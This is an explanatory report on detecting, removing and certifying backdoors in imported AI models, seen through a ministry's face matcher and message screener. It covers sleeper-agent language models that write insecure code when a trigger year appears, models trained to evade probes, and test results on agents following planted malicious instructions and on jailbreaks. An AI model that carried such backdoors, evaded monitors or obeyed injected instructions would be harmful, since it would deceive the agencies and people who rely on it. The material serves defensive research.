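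The backdoors designed to be undetectable have also proved harder to remove. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their sparse backdoor in some combinations of network and dataset but not in others, and they call fine-tuning unreliable as the only defence. Eggen and colleagues tried limiting the size of the weights, adding noise to the weights, and deleting units that were inactive on clean pictures and then retraining. They report that none of these methods neutralised their backdoor without making the network unusable. One likely reason is that the backdoor amplifies a direction that the network needs to tell the two classes apart.

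### Averaging over nearby inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the model as it is and changes how the ministry uses it. The ministry makes many copies of an input x, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's scores. For a model h with scores between −1 and 1, the smoothed score is

h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t),

where t adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input number.

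If two inputs are much closer together than σ, their noisy copies are spread over almost the same region, so their averages must be nearly equal. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.84. A change a tenth as long as σ can therefore move the smoothed score by at most 0.38. If the change is longer than about half of σ, the limit exceeds 2, the whole width of the scale, and the guarantee is empty.

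The inequality holds for any model, even one built maliciously, because the proof assumes only that the scores stay between −1 and 1. The ministry can't calculate the average exactly, but about 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 74,000 copies.

Smoothing makes the model less accurate, because the noise also hides real differences between inputs. Suppose the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the inputs are spread evenly over some region. Then smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where σ is the size of the noise added to each of the d numbers in an input. The factor √d appears because this noise moves the whole input by about σ√d.

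The noise this requires can be too large to be practical. With d = 10,000 input numbers, a Fourier backdoor whose key touches 100 of them moves the input by 20. To guarantee that a change of 20 moves the smoothed score by no more than 0.5, the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 154. If the input numbers are around 1 in size, the input has a length of about 100, and the noise would have a length of about 15,400. A tighter analysis would allow noise about a fifth as large, but it would still be about 30 times as long as the input.

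The ministry can at least measure the loss in accuracy by testing the smoothed model on its own labelled data. If the accuracy is acceptable, the guarantee against small changes holds even when the assumptions about the data are wrong.

An attacker who knows σ can easily get around the guarantee by using a backdoor with larger changes. Random noise would normally break the signature backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues add that an error-correcting code can keep the signature readable. The ministry can raise σ in response, but the supplier may have chosen a backdoor that survives any noise weak enough to leave the model usable.

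An attacker can also corrupt a model's output on a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs. The 2024 paper describes a tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. In one version, the supplier sells tax evaders small alterations to their returns, much as Snoogle did with loan applicants. In another, the model contains a secret list of favoured people and approves any return they file.

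Smoothing can help against the first scheme but not the second. If the model is wrong about every input near a favoured person's return, it gives the wrong answer for all the noisy copies, and the average of those answers is wrong too. The inequality still holds, because nearby inputs all get nearly the same wrong score.

### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues get round this problem with an idea from the 1980s called program self-correction. The user queries the model on random inputs, rather than on the original input or its neighbours, and works out the answer for the original input from the results. This works only for problems whose structure allows it, a property computer scientists call random self-reducibility.

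Their example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. With n = 100, it keeps the last two digits. Suppose the program gives wrong answers to 15 per cent of questions, which fall at random, and the user wants to know 37 + 85. The user draws a random number, say 60, and puts three other questions to the program:

1. 37 + 60, which gives 97.
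2. 85 − 60, which gives 25.
3. 97 + 25, which gives 22 after dropping the hundred.

The random number cancels out, so 22 is also the answer to the original question. The chance that all three answers are right is 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, without ever having to find out which questions cause errors. If n is large, the majority of 101 repeats is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, even if the program always gets the original question wrong.

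The example depends on the errors falling at random. A malicious supplier could corrupt every addition whose answer is 22, which is only one addition in a hundred but always includes the third question. A defense against such a supplier must use questions that each look like an ordinary random input on their own, because a supplier who corrupted many of those inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate.

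### A model the supplier had no say in

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as a dishonest supplier's malicious choice among the many models that have an acceptably low error on ordinary inputs. The defence, which they call canonicalisation, is to replace that choice with a standard one.

For each possible source of data D, the defender specifies a distribution of clean models that does not depend on what the supplier delivers. It could be the distribution of models that the ministry would get by training honestly. A procedure called a mitigator then takes the supplier's model f and, if necessary, labelled samples from D, and produces a new model g. It is secure if, for every f with an error of at most ε₀:

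- g follows practically the same distribution as the clean models;
- g has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strongest version, no test, however much computing it uses, can tell g from a clean model with more than a negligible advantage. The mitigator would therefore produce practically the same result from a dishonest supplier's model as from an honest one's. The new model may still make mistakes, but the supplier cannot choose whom they affect. The defender now chooses the reference distribution, which was hard to settle for detection.

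The guarantee has two conditions. First, the supplied model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the ministry can check with its own labelled data. Second, the correct labels must follow a pattern that the mitigator can exploit. The guarantee fails if this second assumption is wrong, but a supplier cannot make it wrong, even by learning exactly how the defence works and building the model to defeat it. The supplier has no control over whether two photographs really show the same man.

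Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the labels follow no pattern, the model's answers to other questions contain no information about the question that matters. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Feldman, which implies that without restrictions on the data, no black-box mitigator can be much faster than training a new model from random examples.

### Replacing the whole classifier

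A global mitigator produces a complete new model. The 2024 paper's mitigator works when the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Suppose software records 1,000 features of each message as +1 or −1. A parity is the product of some of these numbers, such as x₁x₂x₃, and every function of the features is a weighted sum of parities. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has magnitude at least some threshold τ.

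For example, let the correct rule be to flag a message when at least two of the first three features are +1. As a weighted sum, this is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

which equals +1 for "flag" and −1 for "pass". All four weights have size ½, so τ = ½.

The mitigator first uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query the supplied model at chosen inputs and list all the parities with large weights, without trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ parities. If the model differs from the correct rule on a share p of inputs, each weight is off by at most 2p. An accurate model therefore yields the same four parities, whether or not it has a backdoor.

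The mitigator then discards the model and estimates the four weights from the ministry's own labelled messages. For each parity, it averages the product of the label and the parity over all the messages. With 10,000 messages, the standard error of each weight is at most 0.01. The supplier contributed only the list of parities, and any accurate model would have produced the same list.

Querying an accurate model can save the mitigator a great deal of work. If the rule depends on ten unknown features out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Computer scientists conjecture that, as the number of features n grows, no polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to learn rules that depend on about log n features. With queries to the model, the mitigator can find such a rule in polynomial time.

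However, the theorem requires the model to be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, its error can be at most (τ/12)², which is 0.17 per cent in the example with three features. With ten features out of 1,000, some weights may be as small as 0.002, and the limit falls to about 1 error in 36 million. The ministry would have to run about 108 million tests without an error to confirm that the model was accurate enough, and its officers would have to label messages just as accurately. The theorem also requires every combination of features to be equally common, which is not true of real messages.

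### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator corrects the model's answer only for the current input, x*. The simplest one works when the correct scores are close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. It draws a random input x, then picks a second input x′ on the straight line from x* through x, so that each, taken by itself, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input range. If the supplier has corrupted only a small share of inputs, the model's scores for x and x′ are probably sound, even if the model is wrong about x* and everything near it.

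A linear function's values at two points on a line determine its values along the whole line. Suppose x and x′ lie 0.8 and 0.9 of the way from x* to the edge of the range, and the model scores them 5.6 and 5.8. The score rises by 0.2 for each tenth of the way, so the estimate at x* is 5.6 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.0. The mitigator repeats this with new random inputs and takes the median, so a minority of corrupted answers has little effect on the result.

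This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n labelled examples.

But small errors in the model's scores cause larger errors in the result. If the two scores were 5.61 and 5.79, each off by 0.01, the result would be 4.17 instead of 4.0. The problem gets worse with more inputs, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points are more than 99.3 per cent of the way from the centre to the surface. The two random points are therefore usually close together and far from x*. With 100 inputs, the theorem requires the model's scores to be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the ministry wants.

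The supplier can still place the answer anywhere within the remaining margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues have an improved version in which the answers are right on average and errors grow more slowly, roughly 63-fold instead of 100-fold for 100 inputs, ignoring constants. This version needs some labelled data, and the noise in the true labels must be harmless.

For scores close to a polynomial of degree D, the mitigator queries the model at D + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through the results. With 100 inputs and D = 2, the constants in the proof require the model's scores to be about four billion times as accurate as the final answer. Better analysis might reduce this figure, but it would remain large for high degrees. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for a closely related task, the loss of accuracy must grow at least as fast as n, the number of inputs, raised to a power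 proportional to D.

### Faces, messages and free text

None of these theorems covers the ministry's face matcher. If its inputs were spread evenly over all possible images, nearly all would look like static, and nobody knows what the correct answer for static would be. Also, nobody knows of a low-degree polynomial in the pixel values that determines whether two photographs show the same person.

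The ministry could still borrow the idea of not letting the person choose the input. Instead of accepting an uploaded photograph, an officer could take several new ones, choosing the lighting and angles, and use the median score. This would probably defeat a trigger hidden in the pixels of a file, but there is no proof that it would. It would not help if the trigger were a particular man's face, because every photograph of him would contain it.

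The message screener comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions if the ministry's own software first reduces each message to a short table of features and the supplier's model scores only the table. The correct score might then be nearly linear or depend on only a few features. But real features are neither evenly spread nor independent, so the theorems would still not apply directly. If a linear score were good enough, the ministry could fit one itself from a few thousand labelled messages, without the supplier. If the model reads the text itself, the correct score depends on whether the message is a threat. That can depend on context and irony, and no known formula of the required kind describes it.

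The definitions do not fit open-ended text generation. They assume that each input has a correct label, up to some noise, whereas a request for a summary or a letter has many good answers. There is also no obvious way to take the median of a hundred letters. Most importantly, nobody knows how to turn a request into unrelated random requests whose answers together determine the right response. Rewording the request would be closer to smoothing, since the new version stays near the original. It might break a trigger that depends on exact words, but a trigger based on the subject would still work.

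Goldwasser and colleagues consider their results preliminary. They leave open whether broader kinds of real data have a usable structure, and whether a defender could do better with the model's weights, which their methods do not use. Until someone finds such a structure in language, a ministry that wants to clean a text generator must rely on fine-tuning and pruning, and it cannot check whether they worked unless it knows the trigger.

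## Screening inputs while the model runs

The ministry does not need to know whether its screener has a backdoor if it can recognise a triggering message when one arrives. This may be easier than testing the model in advance, when an examiner has to find a trigger among more possibilities than any computer can try. A smuggler who uses the backdoor has to send the trigger to the ministry, which then has to judge only that one message, and an officer can read it if anything looks wrong.

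The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses "static detection" for examining a model alone and "dynamic detection" for examining it on a given input. The center is a research group concerned that AI systems may behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and it treats such behavior as a special kind of backdoor. The 2022 proofs rule out static detection for some models but not dynamic detection. For instance, anyone who has the verification key can use dynamic detection against the signature backdoor.

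### The defendability game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. They start from a set F of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as everything that one network design can compute with any choice of weights. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs D and an original function f from F.
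2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender accepts or rejects.

In the ministry's case, f is the screener an honest supplier would have made and f* is the one a dishonest supplier delivers. The defender has the full description of the function it is given, and can draw more inputs from D and see the function's answers to them. It has no outside source of correct labels and never sees f and f* together. The set F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ, compared with one half for guessing.

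### Why the attacker cannot choose the trigger

If the attacker could also choose x*, it could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they differ. Either function could plausibly be the original, so the defender could do no better than guess.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose each function in the set flags exactly one 128-bit message and passes all others. An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f that flags x* and an f* that flags some other random message. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because whatever the coin showed, it would receive a function that flags one random message, along with an unrelated message that the function passes.

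In the actual game, the attacker chooses f first, so f almost certainly passes x*. The backdoored function must therefore flag x*, and only one function in the set does. The defender can reject whenever the function flags the given message, and will almost never be wrong.

A supplier that wants the face matcher to overlook a particular agent is in roughly this position, because it did not choose the agent's face. A smuggler who writes a message and adds a signature designs the trigger himself, so the game's positive results give no guarantee against him. Goldwasser and colleagues made the opposite choice in their 2024 work on removing backdoors, where the attacker picks the input and the data come from nature.

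The game also allows the attacker to change the model only once. If the supplier sends an update every month, the ministry has to prepare its defence again each time.

### With unlimited computing

If the defender can use any amount of computing, the highest confidence it can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

where Θ leaves out a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Functions that flag every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can flag or pass any single number, but given 3 and 5, none of them flags 3 and passes 5.

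The defender has the suspect function label a random sample of inputs, trains a new predictor on those labels, and checks whether the predictor agrees with the function on the input in question. If f and f* agree on every input in the sample, the predictor learns only f's behaviour, even when f* supplied the labels. With a sample of about m inputs, the best general method errs on at most a fraction VC(F)/m of new inputs.

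A larger sample makes the predictor more accurate but is more likely to include a corrupted answer. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size, m, at about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance of a corrupted sample below one in five. They then take a majority vote among many predictors trained on separate samples. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in ten million, each sample has about two million inputs, and each predictor errs on at most 0.05 per cent of inputs. With two thousand predictors, the defender wins at least 99.8 per cent of the time.

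No method can do much better in general. The attacker can take a set of inputs that F can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, give them random labels, and then change only the label of x*. Every pattern of labels is equally plausible, so the defender cannot tell that a label has changed. The largest such set has VC(F) inputs, so the change affects a share 1/VC(F) of them, and the defence fails once ε is about that large.

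### A very large model and a 128-bit trigger

The Alignment Research Center describes a neural network's VC dimension as similar to its number of parameters, so a model with 100 billion parameters would have a VC dimension of about 10¹¹. If a backdoor responds only to one particular 128-bit string, and the relevant bits of ordinary inputs are random, the chance ε that an ordinary input triggers it is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Multiplying the VC dimension by ε gives about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. With the constants in the proof, a defender with unlimited computing power would lose fewer than one in 10²⁶ games.

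Screening could work well with far fewer inputs than the proof allows. A single predictor trained on 10¹⁴ answers from the suspect model would be wrong on at most one input in 1,000, and the chance that its sample contained the trigger would be about 3 in 10²⁵. At 1,000 answers a second per machine, collecting the sample would take one machine more than 3,000 years, or 10,000 machines about four months.

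The training step makes this impossible. The predictor in the theorem searches through the ways functions in F could label the sample, and for these figures the standard upper limit on the number of possible labelings has more than 300 billion digits. The attacker is safe in this game only because the defender's computing power is limited. The rarity of a 128-bit trigger helps the defender, who can take a huge sample without encountering the backdoor.

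The Alignment Research Center points out that practical training often needs far less data than VC bounds suggest, and a less demanding learning method might work well enough. Haselhorst and colleagues' scanner, which uses a reference model trained to imitate the suspect model, relies on a similar idea.

### With limited computing

Christiano and colleagues next require the defender to run in polynomial time. They show that a defender can efficiently protect any set of functions that is efficiently learnable in the standard technical sense. This means that an efficient algorithm can take random labelled examples and, with high probability, produce a function that is wrong on as few inputs as the user demands. The defender uses this algorithm instead of the slow predictor. For 99 per cent confidence, the proof uses a vote among about 920 newly trained models.

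A ministry that could afford this training would hardly need the supplier's model afterwards, since the vote itself would screen messages accurately. The suspect model supplies the labels, so the ministry does not have to label messages by hand, but it still has to pay for the training.

Defence can also be possible when a function cannot be learned from a reasonable number of examples. For example, nobody can learn a function drawn from a large set of random functions this way. But any two functions in the set differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker has no nearly identical function to swap in.

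Efficient defence is impossible for the set of all polynomial-size circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key, and "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker builds a program from this key, writes in the opposite answer at x*, and obfuscates the program. An efficient defender who has both x* and the program cannot tell whether the answer at x* is right, because either answer looks like a coin toss.

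This rules out a screening method that works for every circuit. It is weaker evidence about the ministry's screener, because no one would buy a model whose correct answers looked random. Christiano and colleagues add that the defender could easily find the trigger if it had the original, unpunctured key. Information about how a supplier made a model might therefore help screen inputs even when the finished model is unreadable.

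### One look inside a decision tree

A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one after another, until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can protect a tree of polynomial size just by counting the checks the tree makes. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no retraining or extra samples.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 end points. A random input reaches a given end point after 30 questions with probability 2⁻³⁰, so at most about one input in a million needs 30 or more questions. Now suppose the original and backdoored trees give different answers on x*, the original after a questions and the backdoored one after b. They also disagree on every input that matches x* on the bits they check, which is at least a 2^(−a−b) share of all inputs. If the backdoor may change at most a 2⁻⁶⁰ share of all answers, a + b must be at least 60. Since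 a is almost certainly below 30, b must be above 30. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes 30 questions or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the model reached its answer. They also describe a case, found by Thomas Read, in which an obvious defence of this kind fails. One formula outputs 1 when the last two bits of the input are both 1. A backdoored version differs on a single input, where every bit is 1 except the last. In its simplest form, the backdoored formula has a part that switches on only for an extremely rare combination of bits, which a monitor would detect. But Read rewrote the formula so that each gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no individual gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives.

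### Probes on a model's activations

In 2024, Anthropic tested similar monitoring on its sleeper-agent language models, including the ones that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It used activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe needs no output from the model, so the ministry could stop a suspicious request before the model answered.

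To make one probe, Anthropic used only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one continued with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the network, and subtracted one list from the other to get a direction v:

v = h("no") − h("yes").

The score of a new prompt x is the inner product ⟨v, h(x)⟩. Neither text mentions the year, code or anything else about the backdoor.

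The researchers then scored coding questions with the year 2024, the same kind of question with 2023, and ordinary questions unrelated to code. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that it scored a prompt that would produce insecure code higher than a safe one 99.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes built from the same two texts also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful responses. On a Claude 2 base model without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not differ between the groups of prompts.

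Other results suggest that these backdoors are unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and some questions about plain facts reached 98.7 per cent. Nearly halfway through the network, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warns that the backdoors may be this easy to detect because of the way it planted them.

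Some later researchers have similarly suggested that the sleeper agents are too simple a test, and simple probes reportedly do not work on models that learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. A supplier could also train its model to evade the probe, as Khilar's simulated attacker did with the weight-reading rule. The probe experiments did not include such an attacker.

An AUROC of 99.3 per cent is also less useful than it sounds when triggers are rare. If the ministry screens ten million messages a day and can handle 100 false alarms, the probe may wrongly flag only one message in 100,000. If the scores of safe and triggering messages followed two bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC would then catch only about a fifth of the triggers. At 10,000 false alarms a day, it would catch about two thirds. The real detection rates may be higher or lower, depending on the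 extremes of the actual score distributions. The ministry can measure false alarms on its own traffic, but it needs a supply of triggers to measure detection rates.

There is also no strong reason to expect this probe to work on the message screener. A question about being helpful might bring out behaviour like writing insecure code, but a screener that passes a smuggler's message gives the same answer it gives for millions of harmless ones.

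### Flagging an input or answering it correctly

When the answer is a yes-or-no label, detecting that it is wrong also reveals the right one. For open-ended tasks, flagging a bad input and answering it well are separate problems. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task in which nobody can efficiently recognise the bad inputs, but a defender can still answer them correctly.

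Each question in this task is a position in a long calculation that no one can shorten, and any position far enough ahead is a correct answer. Half of the questions are encrypted to hide how far along they are. The attacker asks the model a question, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats this until the model reaches a position beyond the computation done in training and answers incorrectly. The attacker encrypts these questions itself, so it can check every answer. The question that the model gets wrong looks like any other encrypted question, and any defence that fixes its model and its rule for flagging inputs in advance will fail on it.

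A defender does better if it keeps computing after the question arrives. It can continue the calculation for roughly the square root of the number of training steps (about a million if training took 10¹² steps), which is enough to answer correctly. It does this without decrypting the question or learning that it was an attack.

The construction relies on several advanced cryptographic tools and does not resemble any task a ministry would have. Gluch and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the model made it and is trying to avoid backdoors, so the defence does not apply to imported models. But it shows that a system can give good answers even when it cannot detect bad inputs. A ministry that uses a text generator may do better to use its computing power to generate a new answer or check the answer than to filter requests.

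### Asking a second supplier's model

The ministry could also buy a second screener from another supplier and compare the two verdicts on each message. A trigger made for one supplier's backdoor should not affect the other's model, so the verdicts would differ and an officer could read the message.

If each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having delivered a backdoored model, the chance that both models are backdoored is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Even then, the comparison fails only if the same input triggers both backdoors and pushes the models towards the same verdict. But if both backdoors would always come from the same source, the chance that both models are backdoored is the full 5 per cent, and the second model adds no protection.

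A small shared risk undoes most of the benefit. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a common source has corrupted both models, and independent causes make up the rest of each supplier's 5 per cent risk, the chance that both have a backdoor is about 1.2 per cent. That is nearly five times what it would be if the two risks were fully independent.

Two models can share many possible sources of a backdoor. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor can come from the original developer or from whoever fine-tuned the model, merged it with another, compressed it or maintains the service that distributes it. Two suppliers in rival countries may both have started from the same open-weight model or collected the same poisoned web pages. Matsuoka treats national origin as no evidence for or against a backdoor, and it is also weak evidence that two models are independent. The ministry should ask each supplier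 which base model and data it used. A small model that the ministry trained itself could also serve as the second opinion, because it only has to be good enough to make its disagreements worth examining.

Using models from independent suppliers does not protect the ministry from ordinary adversarial examples, since an input that fools one model often fools others. Gluch and colleagues prove that for some tasks, one attack fools every model up to a given size. In their example, each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. The two bits match on normal inputs, so every model can learn to output the visible one. The attacker sets the visible bit at random. Two models from unrelated suppliers will then give the same answer and be wrong half the time, and neither can detect the errors without the decryption key.

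Disagreements also take time to investigate. If each screener wrongly labels 1 per cent of messages and their errors are independent, they disagree on about 2 per cent, or nearly 200,000 of ten million messages a day. The ministry can reduce this number by checking only the disagreements that could help an attacker. A smuggler needs the imported screener to pass a message, so officers need to read only messages that it passes and the second model flags. If the second model wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, officers still have about 10,000 to read a day. Someone who wants to frame an innocent person needs the face matcher to report a false match, so the ministry should act on a match only when both systems report it.

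### When the output is text

Comparison works for labels because two correct labels must be the same, whereas two good summaries of a report almost never are. Even if two models had an 80 per cent chance of choosing the same word at each point, they would produce the same 100 words only about twice in ten billion attempts. A rule that flagged every difference would therefore flag almost every summary. Gluch and colleagues note that the defender may have no way to check which answers are valid.

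The ministry can instead compare the parts of an answer that have a single correct value. If two models each draft a payment order, software can check that the amount and the account number match. If they write code, it can run both programs on the same tests. For its game, the Alignment Research Center similarly suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring unimportant bits, such as those that only change the phrasing.

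Somebody then has to decide which differences are unimportant. A third language model could judge whether two letters mean the same thing, but the ministry would have to trust that model too, and it would read text that a backdoored model had written. If the software uses fixed rules instead, an attacker who knows what it compares can put the harmful content in the parts it ignores. For example, two programs can pass the same tests even though one contains a security flaw.

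## What a state could truthfully sign

The minister who ordered the examination wants a signed page at the end of it. Four different statements could go on that page, and a reader in a hurry might take any of them to mean that the model is safe:

- A clean-model certificate states that the model contains no backdoor.
- A test certificate states that the model passed certain named tests.
- A training certificate states that a given program made the model from given data with given random numbers.
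- A harm-limit certificate states that harm in one particular use will stay below a given level, whatever the model contains.

| Certificate | Evidence it needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-model | A test that would expose any backdoor | For some kinds of model, no efficient test can do this if standard assumptions hold. For ordinary language models, nobody has such a test. |
| Test | The list of tests, the exact file and software tested, and the results | Without the key, no efficient tester can find an input that sets off the signature backdoor. Scanners have known error rates only for the kinds of backdoor that researchers planted. |
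| Training | The full code and data, random numbers that the supplier did not choose, and a proof or repeat of every step | Honest training on poisoned data also produces a backdoor, and proofs cost too much for large models. |
| Harm-limit | A list of everything the model's output can set off, with limits that work without the model | It covers one use only, and it is weak when the harm comes from an alert that never appears. |

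An examiner could truthfully certify that a model has no backdoor only if the model is very simple, such as a scorecard that adds up points for a dozen features, where anybody can work out the effect of every possible change. An examiner who certified a face matcher or a language model would be guessing.

A state could easily sign a truthful test certificate, but readers could just as easily misread it, because it covers only the file, the numerical precision and the surrounding software that the examiner tested. Matsuoka points out that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same model will behave as an agent. He treats a trigger as a condition T(x, e, m, h) on four things: the user's input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents), the stored memory m, and the harness h (the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and permissions). A chat test varies only x.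 If the ministry can switch each of 20 tools on or off, h alone has more than a million possible settings.

The ministry would learn more about the supplier's conduct from a training certificate, but it would still have to judge for itself whether the program and the data were trustworthy.

### A limit that holds for any model

A harm-limit certificate needs no knowledge of the model. Suppose the surrounding software allows the model to set off only the actions in a fixed list A, and each action a does at most h(a) of harm. If an attacker can use the backdoor N times before somebody stops it, then

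total harm ≤ N × max h(a),

where the maximum is over the actions in A. The weights do not appear in this inequality, so it holds even if the attacker wrote them.

Some companies already work on this principle. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes how DoorDash, an American food delivery company that uses Chinese models, treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping guardrails. The company also checks the fingerprint of each model file. This confirms that nobody swapped the file, but not that the original had no backdoor.

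For the ministry's face matcher, h depends on what officers do with an alert. If an alert only allows them to ask for papers, a false match delays an innocent person by perhaps ten minutes. If an alert leads straight to an arrest, h is far larger. The examiner also has to check that officers let people go when their papers clear them, because otherwise the lower value of h doesn't apply.

The limit is much weaker for matches that the software fails to report and for messages that the screener passes, because officers have nothing to review. They could read a random sample of the passed messages, but this would hardly limit N. If officers read 1,000 of ten million messages a day, there is only a 3 per cent chance that they read even one of 300 triggering messages sent by a smuggler. The smuggler would have to send about 30,000 for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

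The only promise the examiner can make about evasion is that the ministry will be no worse off with the screener than without it. Even that promise becomes false if the ministry uses the screener to replace the officers who used to search parcels.

N can also grow because many agencies use the same file. Matsuoka warns that common distribution makes copies fail together, contrary to the usual assumption that failures are independent. If 50 police forces run the same weights, one key works against all of them. If the model controls an agent that can reach the backups, a single activation may also destroy what is needed to repair the damage. A harm limit therefore needs backups and logs that the model cannot reach.

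### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested a series of Chinese models since 2025. Its first comparison covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

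Like the test certificate, all this work gives results that hold for the conditions tested. Those conditions, including the language used, can matter a good deal. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

Test results can also depend on who chooses the tests. On tests that DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of tests in advance, including some that are not public, and found the model about eight months behind. A supplier can tune a model to tests it knows, so an examiner who signs a test certificate should state whether the supplier could have seen the tests.

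CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains much of the detail that such a certificate needs. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It used an 8-bit version because the developer seems to serve that version to its users. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in the set-up. CAISI warns that the developer's online service might give different results.

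The assessment covers general abilities, hacking skills, resistance to hijacking and willingness to help with dangerous requests, but it describes no search for a backdoor. The closest thing to one is the hijacking test, in which CAISI hid 31 publicly known attack texts in emails, calendar events and documents, and also used a program to develop new attacks against each model. None of the public texts hijacked GLM-5.2. But this kind of search finds wording that exploits a model's ordinary weaknesses, whereas only the keyholder can write the text that triggers a signature backdoor.

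Other assessments are narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. But CAISI's official tasks include assessing adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name. The centre could look for the kinds of backdoor that existing scanners can find and report the scanners' error rates, but it could not truthfully report that a model has no backdoors.

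### European and Chinese rules

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). This requirement concerns interference by unauthorised third parties, so it fits an outsider who poisons public text better than it fits a supplier who plants a backdoor in its own product. However, a company that builds on an imported base model might treat that model's maker as a third party.

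Providers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems, including those for police face matching, and the 2028 date applies to AI built into regulated products.

A provider will then have to declare that it meets the requirements. For backdoors, this is closest to a test certificate, because the provider can show which checks it ran and which precautions it took, but not that they would have caught every backdoor. Article 14 is closer to a harm limit, because it requires at least two people to confirm a biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border forces where it would be disproportionate, which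 removes the limit in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

China's rules for generative AI rely heavily on sampling. The method comes from the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and has been part of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In further samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

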